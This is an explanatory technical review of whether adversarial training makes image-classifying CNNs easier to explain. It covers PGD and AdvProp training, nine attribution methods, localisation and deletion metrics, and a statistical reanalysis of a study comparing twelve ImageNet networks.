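# Does adversarial robustness make convolutional networks easier to explain? The evidence on accuracy, out-of-distribution performance and attribution maps

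## Robust networks, changed data and attribution maps: what is being compared

A convolutional neural network for image classification is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "goldfish" or "fireboat". Engineers fit its millions of weights to labelled examples, but nobody can tell from those weights why it returns a particular label. Researchers therefore make attribution maps, which score each pixel or region of the input for its importance to the network's output. Many papers call them saliency maps or heatmaps.

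The field of adversarial robustness studies networks that keep their prediction when someone makes a small change to the input, chosen to do the most harm. It is relevant to explanation because the input gradients of robust networks, which several attribution methods start from, look cleaner to people than those of ordinary networks. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) mention studies suggesting that robust networks are easier for people to understand, but they treat this as still unconfirmed. Testing it requires deciding which networks count as robust, what kinds of changed data they should handle, and what makes one attribution map better than another.

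### From pixels to a label

These networks commonly take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. A convolutional layer slides small filters over this array. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid whose entries are large where the patch of input under the filter resembles the filter's pattern. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps. Resolution falls through the layers, and the last feature maps may have only 14 × 14 cells, each of which depends on a large part of the image.

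The final layer turns these maps into one number per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_C$. On ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind most of the experiments in this area, the standard task has $C = 1{,}000$ classes. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{c} e^{z_c}}$$

The network labels an image with the class it gives the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, which is large when the network gives a low probability to $y$, the correct label of image $x$. A vanilla network is trained this way on unmodified images only. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images from the training distribution that a network labels correctly.

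### Small changes in the worst direction

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed for that image and a particular network, that makes the network give a wrong label. Its size can be measured by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single input value, or the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The choice of norm and a limit $\epsilon$ on it define the threat model, which is the set of changes the attacker may make.

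Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a short argument for why a change can be invisible and still decisive. Take a score that is a plain weighted sum of the inputs, $w^\top x$. An attacker who may move every input by at most $\epsilon$ does best to move each one up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. For an image with 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and $\epsilon = 1/255$ (one brightness step in an 8-bit image, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1), the rise is

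$$\frac{150{,}528\times 0.01}{255}\approx 5.9$$

If that score is a logit and the other logits do not change, the odds of its class increase by a factor of about 365. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Had the attacker moved every input by the same 1/255 but chosen each sign at random, the typical shift in the score would have been about 0.015, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}\approx 388$. This is why a network can classify an image correctly despite visible random noise, yet fail on a change that nobody can see.

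The arithmetic shows that a large number of inputs is enough to make a linear score vulnerable, but not whether deep networks fail for the same reason. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that an adversarial image seems to lie many pieces away from its original. This contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' assumption that the network is linear near an image. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe trained networks as approximately linear near an image, with a few strongly curved directions. Both descriptions could be right, since adjacent pieces can have nearly the same slope.

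### Adversarial training and AdvProp

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The set $\mathcal S$ contains the perturbations that the threat model allows. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change to the image that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the attacked image instead of the original.

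Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training uses an approximation. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the loss gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and corrects each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

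Each round computes the gradient of the loss at the current image and moves every input by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, even though the method is called "descent". The projection $\Pi$ then brings the result back inside the budget. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it clips each input to within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

PGD finds a perturbation with a high loss but doesn't prove that no other perturbation has a higher one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from many random points around the same image, on two datasets of small images, and reached similar loss values each time. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Here, a robust network is one trained to keep its prediction under small worst-case perturbations, which in most of the experiments means training on images perturbed by PGD.

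A network trained this way learns from attacked images only. AdvProp, the scheme that Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, proposed, uses both kinds and has a different purpose: better accuracy on ordinary images. Its objective adds the clean loss to the adversarial one:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

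Earlier attempts to train on a mixture of clean and attacked images had generally lowered accuracy on clean images. Xie and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation was the cause. Batch normalisation rescales a network's activations using their mean and variance over the current batch of images. Clean and attacked images produce activations with different statistics, so a single mean and variance for the mixture fits neither.

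AdvProp therefore keeps two sets of batch-normalisation layers. For each batch of clean images, it first runs PGD through the auxiliary set to make an attacked copy. It then passes the clean batch through the main set and the attacked batch through the auxiliary set, adds the two losses and updates the weights. Both paths share all convolutional filters. At test time, the network drops the auxiliary set and uses only the clean statistics. An attribution map of an AdvProp network thus reflects filters trained partly on attacked images but run with the normalisation for clean ones, so the network differs from a robust network in more than the proportion of attacked images in training. Labels such as PGD-1 and PGD-5 for AdvProp networks give the number of attack steps per image. Those steps require a lot of computation, which *Fast AdvProp* (2022) attempts to reduce.

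### Three things called out-of-distribution performance

A test image is out of distribution when it differs systematically from the training images. Papers use the term for largely unrelated quantities. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, list out-of-distribution accuracy among their criteria, and in their table of networks they use accuracy under a PGD attack to represent it. Xie and colleagues test on blurred, foggy and restyled photographs.

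Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. Both must be stated because they affect the result. A larger budget $\epsilon$ lowers the accuracy, while a weak attack can miss the worst perturbations, so the measured accuracy is higher than the true worst case. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues add that training against perturbations in one norm may not protect a network against perturbations in another.

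Natural-shift accuracy is accuracy on unattacked images that differ from the training data in source, style, context or quality. "Natural" means only that nobody has optimised the change against the network. The test sets that Xie and colleagues use include ImageNet-C, Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to photographs, each at five levels of severity. Stylized-ImageNet uses style transfer to remove local texture while keeping the overall shapes. ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 real photographs that were selected adversarially, for hard scenes such as fog and partly hidden objects. Accuracy on ImageNet-A still counts as natural-shift accuracy because no pixels were altered.

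The phrase can also refer to images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as static noise or an object outside those categories. These images have no correct label, so accuracy doesn't apply, and the network should instead have low confidence. Softmax probabilities add up to one and a standard classifier has no output for "none of these", so the ideal response is 0.001 for each class. *Deep saliency* (He and Pugeault, 2018) describes earlier work that used evolutionary algorithms and gradient ascent to construct patterns that a network assigned to a specific class with high confidence. Success on this measure doesn't imply success on the other two, since a network that returned 0.001 for every class on every image would pass perfectly but be useless for labelling.

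### Nine ways to draw an attribution map

Nourelahi and colleagues sort nine attribution methods into families by where the information in the map comes from. Gradient-based methods use the derivative of the output with respect to the input pixels. The plainest of them, called Gradient, goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*:

$$M_{ij}=\max_{c}\left|\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x_{ijc}}\right|$$

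Here $x_{ijc}$ is colour channel $c$ of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and the map keeps the largest derivative magnitude across the three channels. The reasoning is that near a given image the logit $z_y$ is roughly a weighted sum of the inputs, with the derivatives as weights. A small change to a bright pixel would therefore change the logit a lot.

Versions of the method differ in a detail that is easy to miss. Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the logit; Nourelahi and colleagues describe the gradient of the confidence score, which comes after softmax. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

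$$\nabla_x p_y=p_y\Big(\nabla_x z_y-\sum_k p_k\nabla_x z_k\Big)$$

so the gradient of the probability also responds to pixels that affect rival classes, and it shrinks towards zero as $p_y$ approaches one. Two maps that both go by the name Gradient can differ for this reason alone.

Sensitivity at a point is also a poor guide to contribution once a function has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, all of it because of $x$, yet the slope at $x=2$ is zero and Gradient gives the input no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, to the actual input:

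$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in output. In general, the attributions add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how they are distributed among pixels. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that integrating along other paths also satisfies completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight path had certain further properties, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point to counterexamples that other researchers have since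 published and offer their own characterisations. The attributions also depend on the baseline. Because of the factor $x_i-x'_i$, an input that equals its baseline value always scores zero, so with a black baseline, the black parts of a black dog receive no attribution.

SHAP, which Nourelahi and colleagues classify as a gradient-based method, approximates the average effect of deleting a pixel over all combinations of the other pixels being present or absent.

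CAM-based methods work from the last convolutional feature maps and never differentiate down to the pixels. CAM (class activation mapping) adds up those feature maps, weighting each by the weight that connects its average value to the class in the final layer. That requires a network which averages each feature map to one number immediately before the final layer, and some architectures do not. GradCAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, obtains weights for any convolutional network from the gradient at the feature maps $A^k$:

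$$\alpha_k^y=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^y=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^y A^k\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map. The coefficient $\alpha_k^y$ measures how much the logit would rise, on average, if feature map $k$ became more active, and the outer ReLU discards regions that count against the class. Where CAM applies, the $\alpha_k^y$ equal CAM's weights up to a constant factor. The GradCAM map has the same coarse resolution as the feature maps. Enlarging it to the size of the image makes it look like a soft blob, whatever the network.

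Perturbation-based methods change the input and record how the output changes. An early version in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covers one part of the image at a time and records the effect on the classification. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest blurred mask that lowers confidence in the target class as far as possible. Extremal Perturbation averages four such maps, each optimised with a different fixed size for the important region. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) multiplies the image by thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's score on the masked image. LIME switches superpixels (small patches of similar colour) on and off at random and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which patches are present.

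RISE and LIME need only the network's outputs, whereas Gradient depends on the derivative through every layer. A training procedure could therefore greatly change the maps from one type of method while barely changing those from another.

### Scoring a map

Two common scores compare the map with a box that a person drew around the main object. The Pointing Game uses only the map's highest pixel. The map counts as a hit if that pixel falls inside the box, and the score is the share of hits.

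Weakly supervised localisation, so called because the network is trained with labels but no boxes, uses more of the map. The procedure draws a box around the pixels above a threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues, for instance, set the threshold at 15% of the maximum and box the largest connected segment. The procedure then compares this box with the annotated one by computing their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Nourelahi and colleagues count the map as correct if the IoU exceeds 0.5. If two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels are displaced sideways by 30 pixels, their IoU is 7,000/13,000, or 0.54, and the map passes. At 40 pixels, the IoU is 6,000/14,000, or 0.43, and the map fails.

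Deletion and Insertion need no human annotation. Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, and plots the probability of the target class as pixels are removed. If the ranking is good, the probability drops sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Nourelahi and colleagues change 448 pixels at a time, or 112 steps for a 224 × 224 image.

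A pixel can be "removed" in more than one way. Nourelahi and colleagues set it to zero, which is mid grey for their networks, and start Insertion from an image of zeros. Petsiuk and colleagues also delete pixels by setting them to a constant value, but they start Insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the image. They do this because regions pasted onto a uniform background have sharp outlines that can mislead a classifier, as when a network takes an oval region for a balloon. Insertion scores from the two versions are not comparable. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers Deletion because its first steps stay close to a real photograph, while Insertion starts far from one.

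Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to this kind of test, arguing that the score may drop merely because the network was not trained on images with holes in them. Both areas also depend on how confident the network is to begin with, which makes them unreliable for comparing networks.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Suppose a network recognises boats by the water around them, perhaps because nearly every boat in its training set was afloat and water was the easier pattern to learn. An attribution map that highlights the water is faithful, since it marks what the network uses, but it looks wrong to someone expecting to see the boat highlighted. A map that outlines the hull would be plausible, meaning that it marks what a person expects, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict how the network will label a boat on a trailer.

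The Pointing Game and weakly supervised localisation would give a higher score to the map that outlines the hull. Both assume that the evidence for a label lies on the annotated object, so when a network relies on evidence elsewhere, a method that correctly shows this scores worse. Petsiuk and colleagues made this criticism using the example of a car and the road under it, and designed Deletion and Insertion as the alternative. For the boat network, deleting the water would quickly lower the probability of the label, so the faithful map would score better. These two metrics are therefore meant to measure faithfulness, but they do so using images unlike any photograph.

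Most papers that use these scores hold the network fixed and compare methods. Results are harder to interpret when the method is fixed and the networks differ. If a perfectly faithful method were applied to both the first network and a second one that recognises boats by their hulls, the second would score far higher in the Pointing Game. The two maps would still be equally good explanations, of networks that rely on different things. Nourelahi and colleagues define "explainable" as scoring high on the four metrics, so a rise in a robust network's localisation score could mean that the maps describe the network more accurately or that the network relies more on the object.

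## Twelve ImageNet networks and nine attribution methods: where robust training helped

Nourelahi, Kotthoff, Chen and Nguyen (2022, revised 2023) applied nine attribution methods from three families to matched pairs of vanilla and robust networks. Their experiment helps to distinguish two possible effects of robust training. If it makes a network rely more on the object, localisation scores should rise whichever method draws the maps. If it only makes the gradient easier to read, scores should rise for gradient-based methods and stay roughly the same for the others.

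### Matched pairs of networks

The study covers five architectures: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2. Each has a vanilla version and a version trained on PGD-perturbed images. Two AdvProp versions of ResNet-50 bring the total to twelve. The two networks in each pair have the same layers, so if the attribution method runs with the same settings on both, any difference between their maps comes from their trained weights.

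Two of the authors had already worked with robust versions of three of these architectures, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) describe the training in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*. For each training image, PGD took seven steps of length 0.5, keeping the total change to an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 3. Training ran for 90 passes through ImageNet. The largest allowed change can shift all 150,528 input values by about 2/255 each or turn three black pixels white.

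Robust training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to 57.9% and raised its accuracy under the same attack from 0.35% to 36.1%. A robust network therefore mislabels many more ordinary photographs than its standard counterpart, which complicates any comparison of their attribution maps.

### Which images count

Nourelahi and colleagues use two sets of 2,000 images, one that the networks label correctly and one drawn at random. The first set keeps labelling errors out of the comparison but leans towards easy photographs. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, only 27,343 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images were labelled correctly by both the vanilla and the robust ResNet-50.

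The images also show a single annotated object in a fairly small box. A large box would be too easy to hit. If the box covered 60% of the image, a map that marked the entire image would have an IoU of 0.6 and pass the localisation test without locating anything. In the Pointing Game, a random pixel would hit the same box 60% of the time.

Testing only on images of single objects favours some methods, because it leaves out a task they do badly. Selvaraju and colleagues compared maps for "cat" and "dog" on a photograph containing both animals. The pixel-level gradient methods they tried produced nearly the same map for either label, whereas GradCAM highlighted the cat for one and the dog for the other. When an image contains only one object, a map that outlines whatever object is there scores as well as a map specific to the label. A high localisation score for a gradient-based method on these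 images is therefore weak evidence that its map is specific to the label.

### One setting does not suit both kinds of network

Nourelahi and colleagues tuned the attribution methods' settings separately for each network. The largest adjustment was to Meaningful Perturbation, which improves a blurred mask step by step. They ran it for 500 steps on vanilla networks but only 10 on most of the robust ones.

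In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) studied how much attribution maps depend on settings such as the number of optimization steps. On robust versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, Meaningful Perturbation maps settled within about 10 steps, compared with the default of 300. On the vanilla versions, the maps kept changing dramatically with the number of steps. Stopping both after 10 steps would therefore compare settled maps from the robust networks with maps from the vanilla networks that were still changing.

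The width of the blur is harder to choose because it affects the two kinds of network in opposite ways. As Bansal and colleagues widened it, the maps of the vanilla ResNet-50 became noisier and more scattered, while those of the robust one became smoother and more concentrated, so no value is neutral. Tuning the width separately for each network is reasonable, but any difference in score then reflects both the network and its settings.

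These effects can be large. Bansal and colleagues varied common settings of four methods on 1,735 images and measured how much each image's localisation score changed. The average standard deviation was 51% of the mean score for vanilla networks and 31% for robust ones. With a method that slides a grey patch across the image, changing the patch's side length by one pixel produced a deviation of about 10% of the mean. Averaging over 2,000 images smooths out much of the variation from random seeds, but it doesn't remove the effect of a setting that shifts most maps in the same direction.

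### The gain is confined to gradient-based maps

Nourelahi and colleagues found that, on the correctly labelled images, robust networks localised objects better than vanilla ones under the gradient-based methods (Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP), with a p-value below 0.003. They found no significant difference under the CAM-based and perturbation-based methods.

This fits the second case better than the first. If robust training had moved the networks' evidence from the background onto the object, the RISE and GradCAM maps should have shown it too. RISE in particular depends only on the network's outputs, so a change large enough to affect those outputs should appear in its maps.

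The argument has limits, since a test that finds no significant difference has not found equality, and how much weight it carries depends on what the test counted. Nourelahi and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which puts the scores of both groups in one ranking and asks whether one group tends to rank higher. Suppose that each network contributed a single score. Ten scores can divide into two groups of five in

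$$\binom{10}{5}=252$$

ways. Even if all five robust networks had beaten all five vanilla ones, the p-value could not have been smaller than 1/252, or about 0.004, and twice that for a two-sided test. A value below 0.003 must come from smaller units than networks.

The unit of analysis could be either one method on one network or a single image. If it is one method on one network, the three gradient-based methods supply 15 scores on each side. Those scores are not independent, because all three methods use the same derivatives and each network appears three times. If the unit is a single image, the samples are large enough to make small differences significant. With 2,000 images a side and hit rates near one half, a gap of about five percentage points would be enough, and one pair of networks could produce it. In either case, the p-value makes chance in these scores an unlikely explanation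 of the difference, but it does not establish that a sixth architecture would show the same difference, since the study has only five pairs.

On the random images, by contrast, vanilla networks score higher under the perturbation-based methods. Misclassification is a plausible cause. At the clean accuracies that Chen and colleagues measured for ResNet-50, a random draw of 2,000 images would include roughly 840 that the robust version mislabels and 480 that the vanilla version does. There is little reason to expect a map for a wrong label to fall on the annotated object. A map for the right label is little better if the network gives that label a probability near zero, because masking then has little probability to change. If so, the vanilla networks score higher because they classify better, and their advantage is not evidence that the robust maps are worse explanations. The advantage still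 matters to anyone who has to explain predictions on unselected images.

### Why GradCAM barely changes

GradCAM gains nothing from robust training even though it uses gradients, probably because it computes them only back to the last feature maps and uses them only to weight those maps.

In networks to which CAM also applies, even this step involves very little, because the derivative of the logit is

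$$\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{w_k^y}{Z}$$

where $w_k^y$ is the weight connecting feature map $k$ to class $y$, and $Z$ is again the number of cells in a map. The right-hand side contains neither the image nor the position. Every picture gets the same weights for the same class, so there is no noisy gradient for robust training to clean up. CAM applies to GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2, but not to AlexNet, which has fully connected layers between its last feature maps and the logits.

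The effect of robust training on the forward pass is consistent with this. Chen and colleagues fed clean and noisy versions of the same images to vanilla and robust versions of AlexNet and compared how jagged the resulting feature maps were. The robust network's first-layer filters blocked most of the added noise, while the vanilla network's let it through. Differences remained in higher layers, but they concluded that most of the noise removal happens early. An attribution method that reads only the last layer therefore uses features computed after most of that removal.

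All of this is inferred from how the methods work, and one finding seems to conflict with it. Chen and colleagues also labelled each network channel by comparing the areas where it responds with the objects, parts, colours and textures that people had outlined. In GoogLeNet, robust training increased the number of colour detectors by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, but reduced object detectors by 20% and part detectors by 26%. The increases in colour and texture channels were often larger in the higher layers, which GradCAM uses. This finding alone might suggest that GradCAM would localise objects worse in a robust network.

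Simpler features alone might have made the GradCAM maps less centred on the object, but the same robust networks also rely much more on shape. When shown images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, they chose the object matching the outline in about 67% of the cases where they chose either object, compared with about 25% for vanilla networks. A network that adds up simple features over the whole outline of an object could still produce a GradCAM map centred on it. The lack of a significant difference may therefore be the result of two changes that roughly cancel.

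A less interesting explanation is that the localisation score cannot detect an improvement in such coarse maps. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on one CNN and seven transformers or hybrids. With annotated boxes, CAM-based methods had the highest localisation scores on the CNN and on most of the other networks. Scoring against exact object outlines instead showed that this lead was largely due to saturation. A box includes background around the object, so a soft blob in roughly the right place already gets the maximum score, and a sharper map cannot score higher. The small boxes in the twelve-network study reduce this problem but don't remove it.

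### Why methods that mask the image gain little

The perturbation-based methods need a different explanation, since they do respond to everything that happens in the network. Bansal and colleagues offered one for a related result. They found that robust networks had more stable gradient maps than vanilla networks, but not consistently more stable LIME maps. They suggested that robust networks resist changes to individual pixels but not the removal of whole patches or superpixels.

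Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose that a method replaces a square of 50 × 50 pixels with grey, and that the typical change to each of its 7,500 values is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Euclidean length of the change is then

$$0.25\times\sqrt{7{,}500}\approx 21.7$$

or about seven times the budget of 3 on which the networks trained. Adversarial training gives no guarantee about what a network does that far from the original image. RISE and LIME commonly remove more than one such square at a time, so nearly every image they feed to the network lies outside the region in which training shaped its behaviour.

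Meaningful Perturbation is a perturbation method that follows gradients to find its mask. Easier gradients would explain why it runs fifty times faster on robust networks. But the finished mask still depends on how the network responds to a blurred region, which pixel-level robustness does not cover. This would explain why perturbation methods as a whole show no significant gain in localisation.

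### Two architectures account for the average gain

Splitting the results by architecture weakens any general claim about robust networks. The differences in mean localisation score are as follows.

| Architecture | Robust minus vanilla, in points |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +7.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | +6.4 |
| GoogLeNet | +1.7 |
| MobileNet-v2 | +0.3 |
| AlexNet | −2.0 |

The average gain is 2.7 points, all of it from ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, since the other three differences add up to zero. Treating the five architectures as a sample gives a standard error of about 1.8 points and a 95% interval from roughly −2 to +8, which includes both no gain and a gain as large as ResNet-50's. An experiment run only on ResNet-50, a common choice in this field, would have made robust training look much better than one run only on AlexNet.

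The pattern may be related to capacity. In their standard versions, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 have about 24 and 26 million weights before the final classifier, while GoogLeNet has about 6 million and MobileNet-v2 about 2 million. AlexNet is large overall, but nearly all of its weights are in its fully connected layers, with only about 2.5 million in its convolutional layers. Ranking the networks by these counts, using the convolutional count for AlexNet, gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their gains. Chen and colleagues observe that individual channels in robust networks respond to fewer kinds of input, and infer that a robust network needs more channels for the same task. A small network may have too few. This explanation is a guess, because it rests on five architectures that differ in many other ways. Testing it would require varying the width of one architecture while keeping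 everything else the same.

Architecture also affects attribution quality without any adversarial training. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) evaluated 23 attribution methods with a protocol they built for comparing networks, which the usual deletion test does not allow. They found that attribution quality changes consistently with network design, and that some standard design choices improve it. Their protocol measures something closer to faithfulness than to localisation, so the two sets of results may rank designs differently. Both show that a method's score on one backbone is a poor guide to its score on another.

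### The best methods are not the ones that gained

Across the twelve networks, GradCAM and RISE performed best of the nine methods and Meaningful Perturbation performed worst. Robust training helped gradient-based maps, a family that includes neither GradCAM nor RISE, so the benefit has limited practical value for someone free to choose the method. GradCAM ranks higher than the gradient-based methods, and using it on a vanilla ResNet-50 avoids the loss of 18 percentage points in clean accuracy that comes with robust training.

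GradCAM had already localised objects better than plain gradients on a vanilla network. Selvaraju and colleagues tested both on VGG-16, an older CNN, and counted an answer as correct only if both the label and the box were right. The error was 56.5% for GradCAM and 61.1% for the gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues. Both figures include the 30.4% of images that VGG-16 mislabelled. Among the correctly labelled images, GradCAM's box was right about 62% of the time and the gradient method's about 56%. That gap of six or seven points is similar to the gain from robust training on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, although the test images and the averaging differ.

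The two leading methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. GradCAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. RISE needs a forward pass for each of its thousands of masked images, which makes it too slow for many uses that need an immediate explanation. GradCAM, however, cannot explain a commercial service that returns only outputs. Meaningful Perturbation needs a forward and a backward pass for each of its 500 steps. On most robust networks, the reduction to 10 steps removes 98% of that computation, but the method still ranks last.

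The ranking applies to CNNs. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, rankings from a CNN did not transfer reliably to transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with the others. CAM-based methods did poorly on transformers that use a linear form of this exchange, which takes less computation. On transformers that compare all patches with one another, small changes to the input could alter the CAM-based maps considerably. The benchmark compared architectures but not training procedures, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training would help any method on a transformer.

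### Newer robust networks

All five architectures in the twelve-network study date from 2018 or earlier. No one seems to have published a repetition on newer robust networks such as ConvNeXt, a CNN whose design borrows from transformers, although such networks are available. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studies how robust networks categorise images, but does not test their attribution maps. It covers robust versions of ConvNeXt-L, ResNet-101 and two transformers, along with 17 more robust ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection and ranking.

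The closest recent experiment on attribution maps is *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), which combines adversarial training with smoothing of the feature maps. It measures the sparsity and stability of gradient-based maps. A sparse, stable map can still miss the object, so the results neither confirm nor contradict the localisation gains reported in 2022.

A repetition would also have to account for a different threat model. The four main networks in the categorisation study were trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 4/255. Changing every input value by that amount gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 6.1, twice what Chen and colleagues allowed, but unlike their limit, this one prevents an attacker from turning even one black pixel white. If the gain in localisation depends on which small changes a network has learned to ignore, ConvNeXt could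 differ from ResNet-50 as much because of the threat model as because of its architecture. Training ResNet-50 under both budgets first would separate the two effects.

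## Accuracy, adversarial accuracy and explanation scores in the same twelve networks

Comparing each robust network with its vanilla counterpart isolates the effect of adversarial training. Ranking all twelve networks together shows whether better classifiers tend to get better attribution maps. Nourelahi and colleagues examined this for both accuracy on clean images and out-of-distribution accuracy.

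### Three kinds of training on one architecture

ResNet-50 is the only architecture in the study with vanilla, robust and AdvProp versions. The localisation column below gives the mean weakly supervised localisation score, and all figures are percentages. Chen and colleagues measured the accuracies in the vanilla and robust rows. The clean accuracy for AdvProp comes from Xie and colleagues, who trained their ResNet-50 with five attack steps per image.

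| ResNet-50 version | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 76.1 | 0.35 | 46.1 |
| AdvProp (two versions) | 77.1 | 69.0–73.6 | 48.1–50.1 |
| Robust | 57.9 | 36.1 | 53.3 |

Neither clean accuracy nor adversarial accuracy predicts localisation in these networks. The AdvProp networks beat the vanilla one on both clean accuracy and localisation, so the two don't strictly trade off, even though the robust network localises best and has by far the lowest clean accuracy. The AdvProp networks also have about twice the robust network's adversarial accuracy but localise less well.

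The networks rank differently on the Pointing Game, where the PGD-5 version of AdvProp scores below the vanilla network, probably because one measurement is faulty. PGD-5 scores 91.1 with CAM but only 58.8 with GradCAM. These scores should be nearly the same, because on a ResNet-50 the two methods' weights differ only by a constant factor, which doesn't move a map's highest point.

The mean covers nine methods, so raising the GradCAM score to match CAM's would add

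$$\frac{91.1-58.8}{9}\approx 3.6$$

points to it. The low GradCAM score is what pulls PGD-5 below vanilla. GradCAM could legitimately differ from CAM if it started from the probability instead of the logit, but that choice would presumably have hurt the vanilla network's score as well. A mistake in applying GradCAM to this one network seems more likely, and the ranking shouldn't count against AdvProp until someone has repeated the measurement.

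### Rank correlations across all twelve

A rank correlation measures whether two orderings of the same networks agree. Spearman's version takes the difference $d$ between each network's two ranks and computes

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The values below come from a separate calculation on the scores that Nourelahi and colleagues published for correctly labelled images. The last column gives a rough 95% interval.

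| Comparison | Networks | ρ | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy and localisation | 12 | −0.20 | −0.7 to +0.4 |
| Clean accuracy and Pointing Game | 12 | −0.13 | −0.7 to +0.5 |
| Clean accuracy and Insertion | 12 | +0.96 | +0.9 to +1.0 |
| Adversarial accuracy and localisation | 12 | +0.27 | −0.4 to +0.7 |
| Adversarial accuracy and localisation, without AdvProp | 10 | +0.53 | −0.2 to +0.9 |

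Only Insertion shows a clear relationship, but its area under the curve depends on the network's confidence as well as on the map. The other four intervals include zero but are wide enough to include a fairly strong relationship. The data are compatible with more accurate networks having noticeably worse maps, somewhat better ones, or maps of similar quality.

With only twelve networks, a single one can change the correlation substantially. If the most accurate network moved from the worst localisation score to the best while the other eleven kept their order, the correlation would rise by 0.46, more than twice the size of the −0.20 in the first row.

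Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the networks as twelve independent cases. Four of them are versions of ResNet-50, and the other eight are four pairs that each share an architecture. Networks with the same architecture resemble one another in ways unrelated to accuracy, so the study contains between five and twelve independent pieces of evidence.

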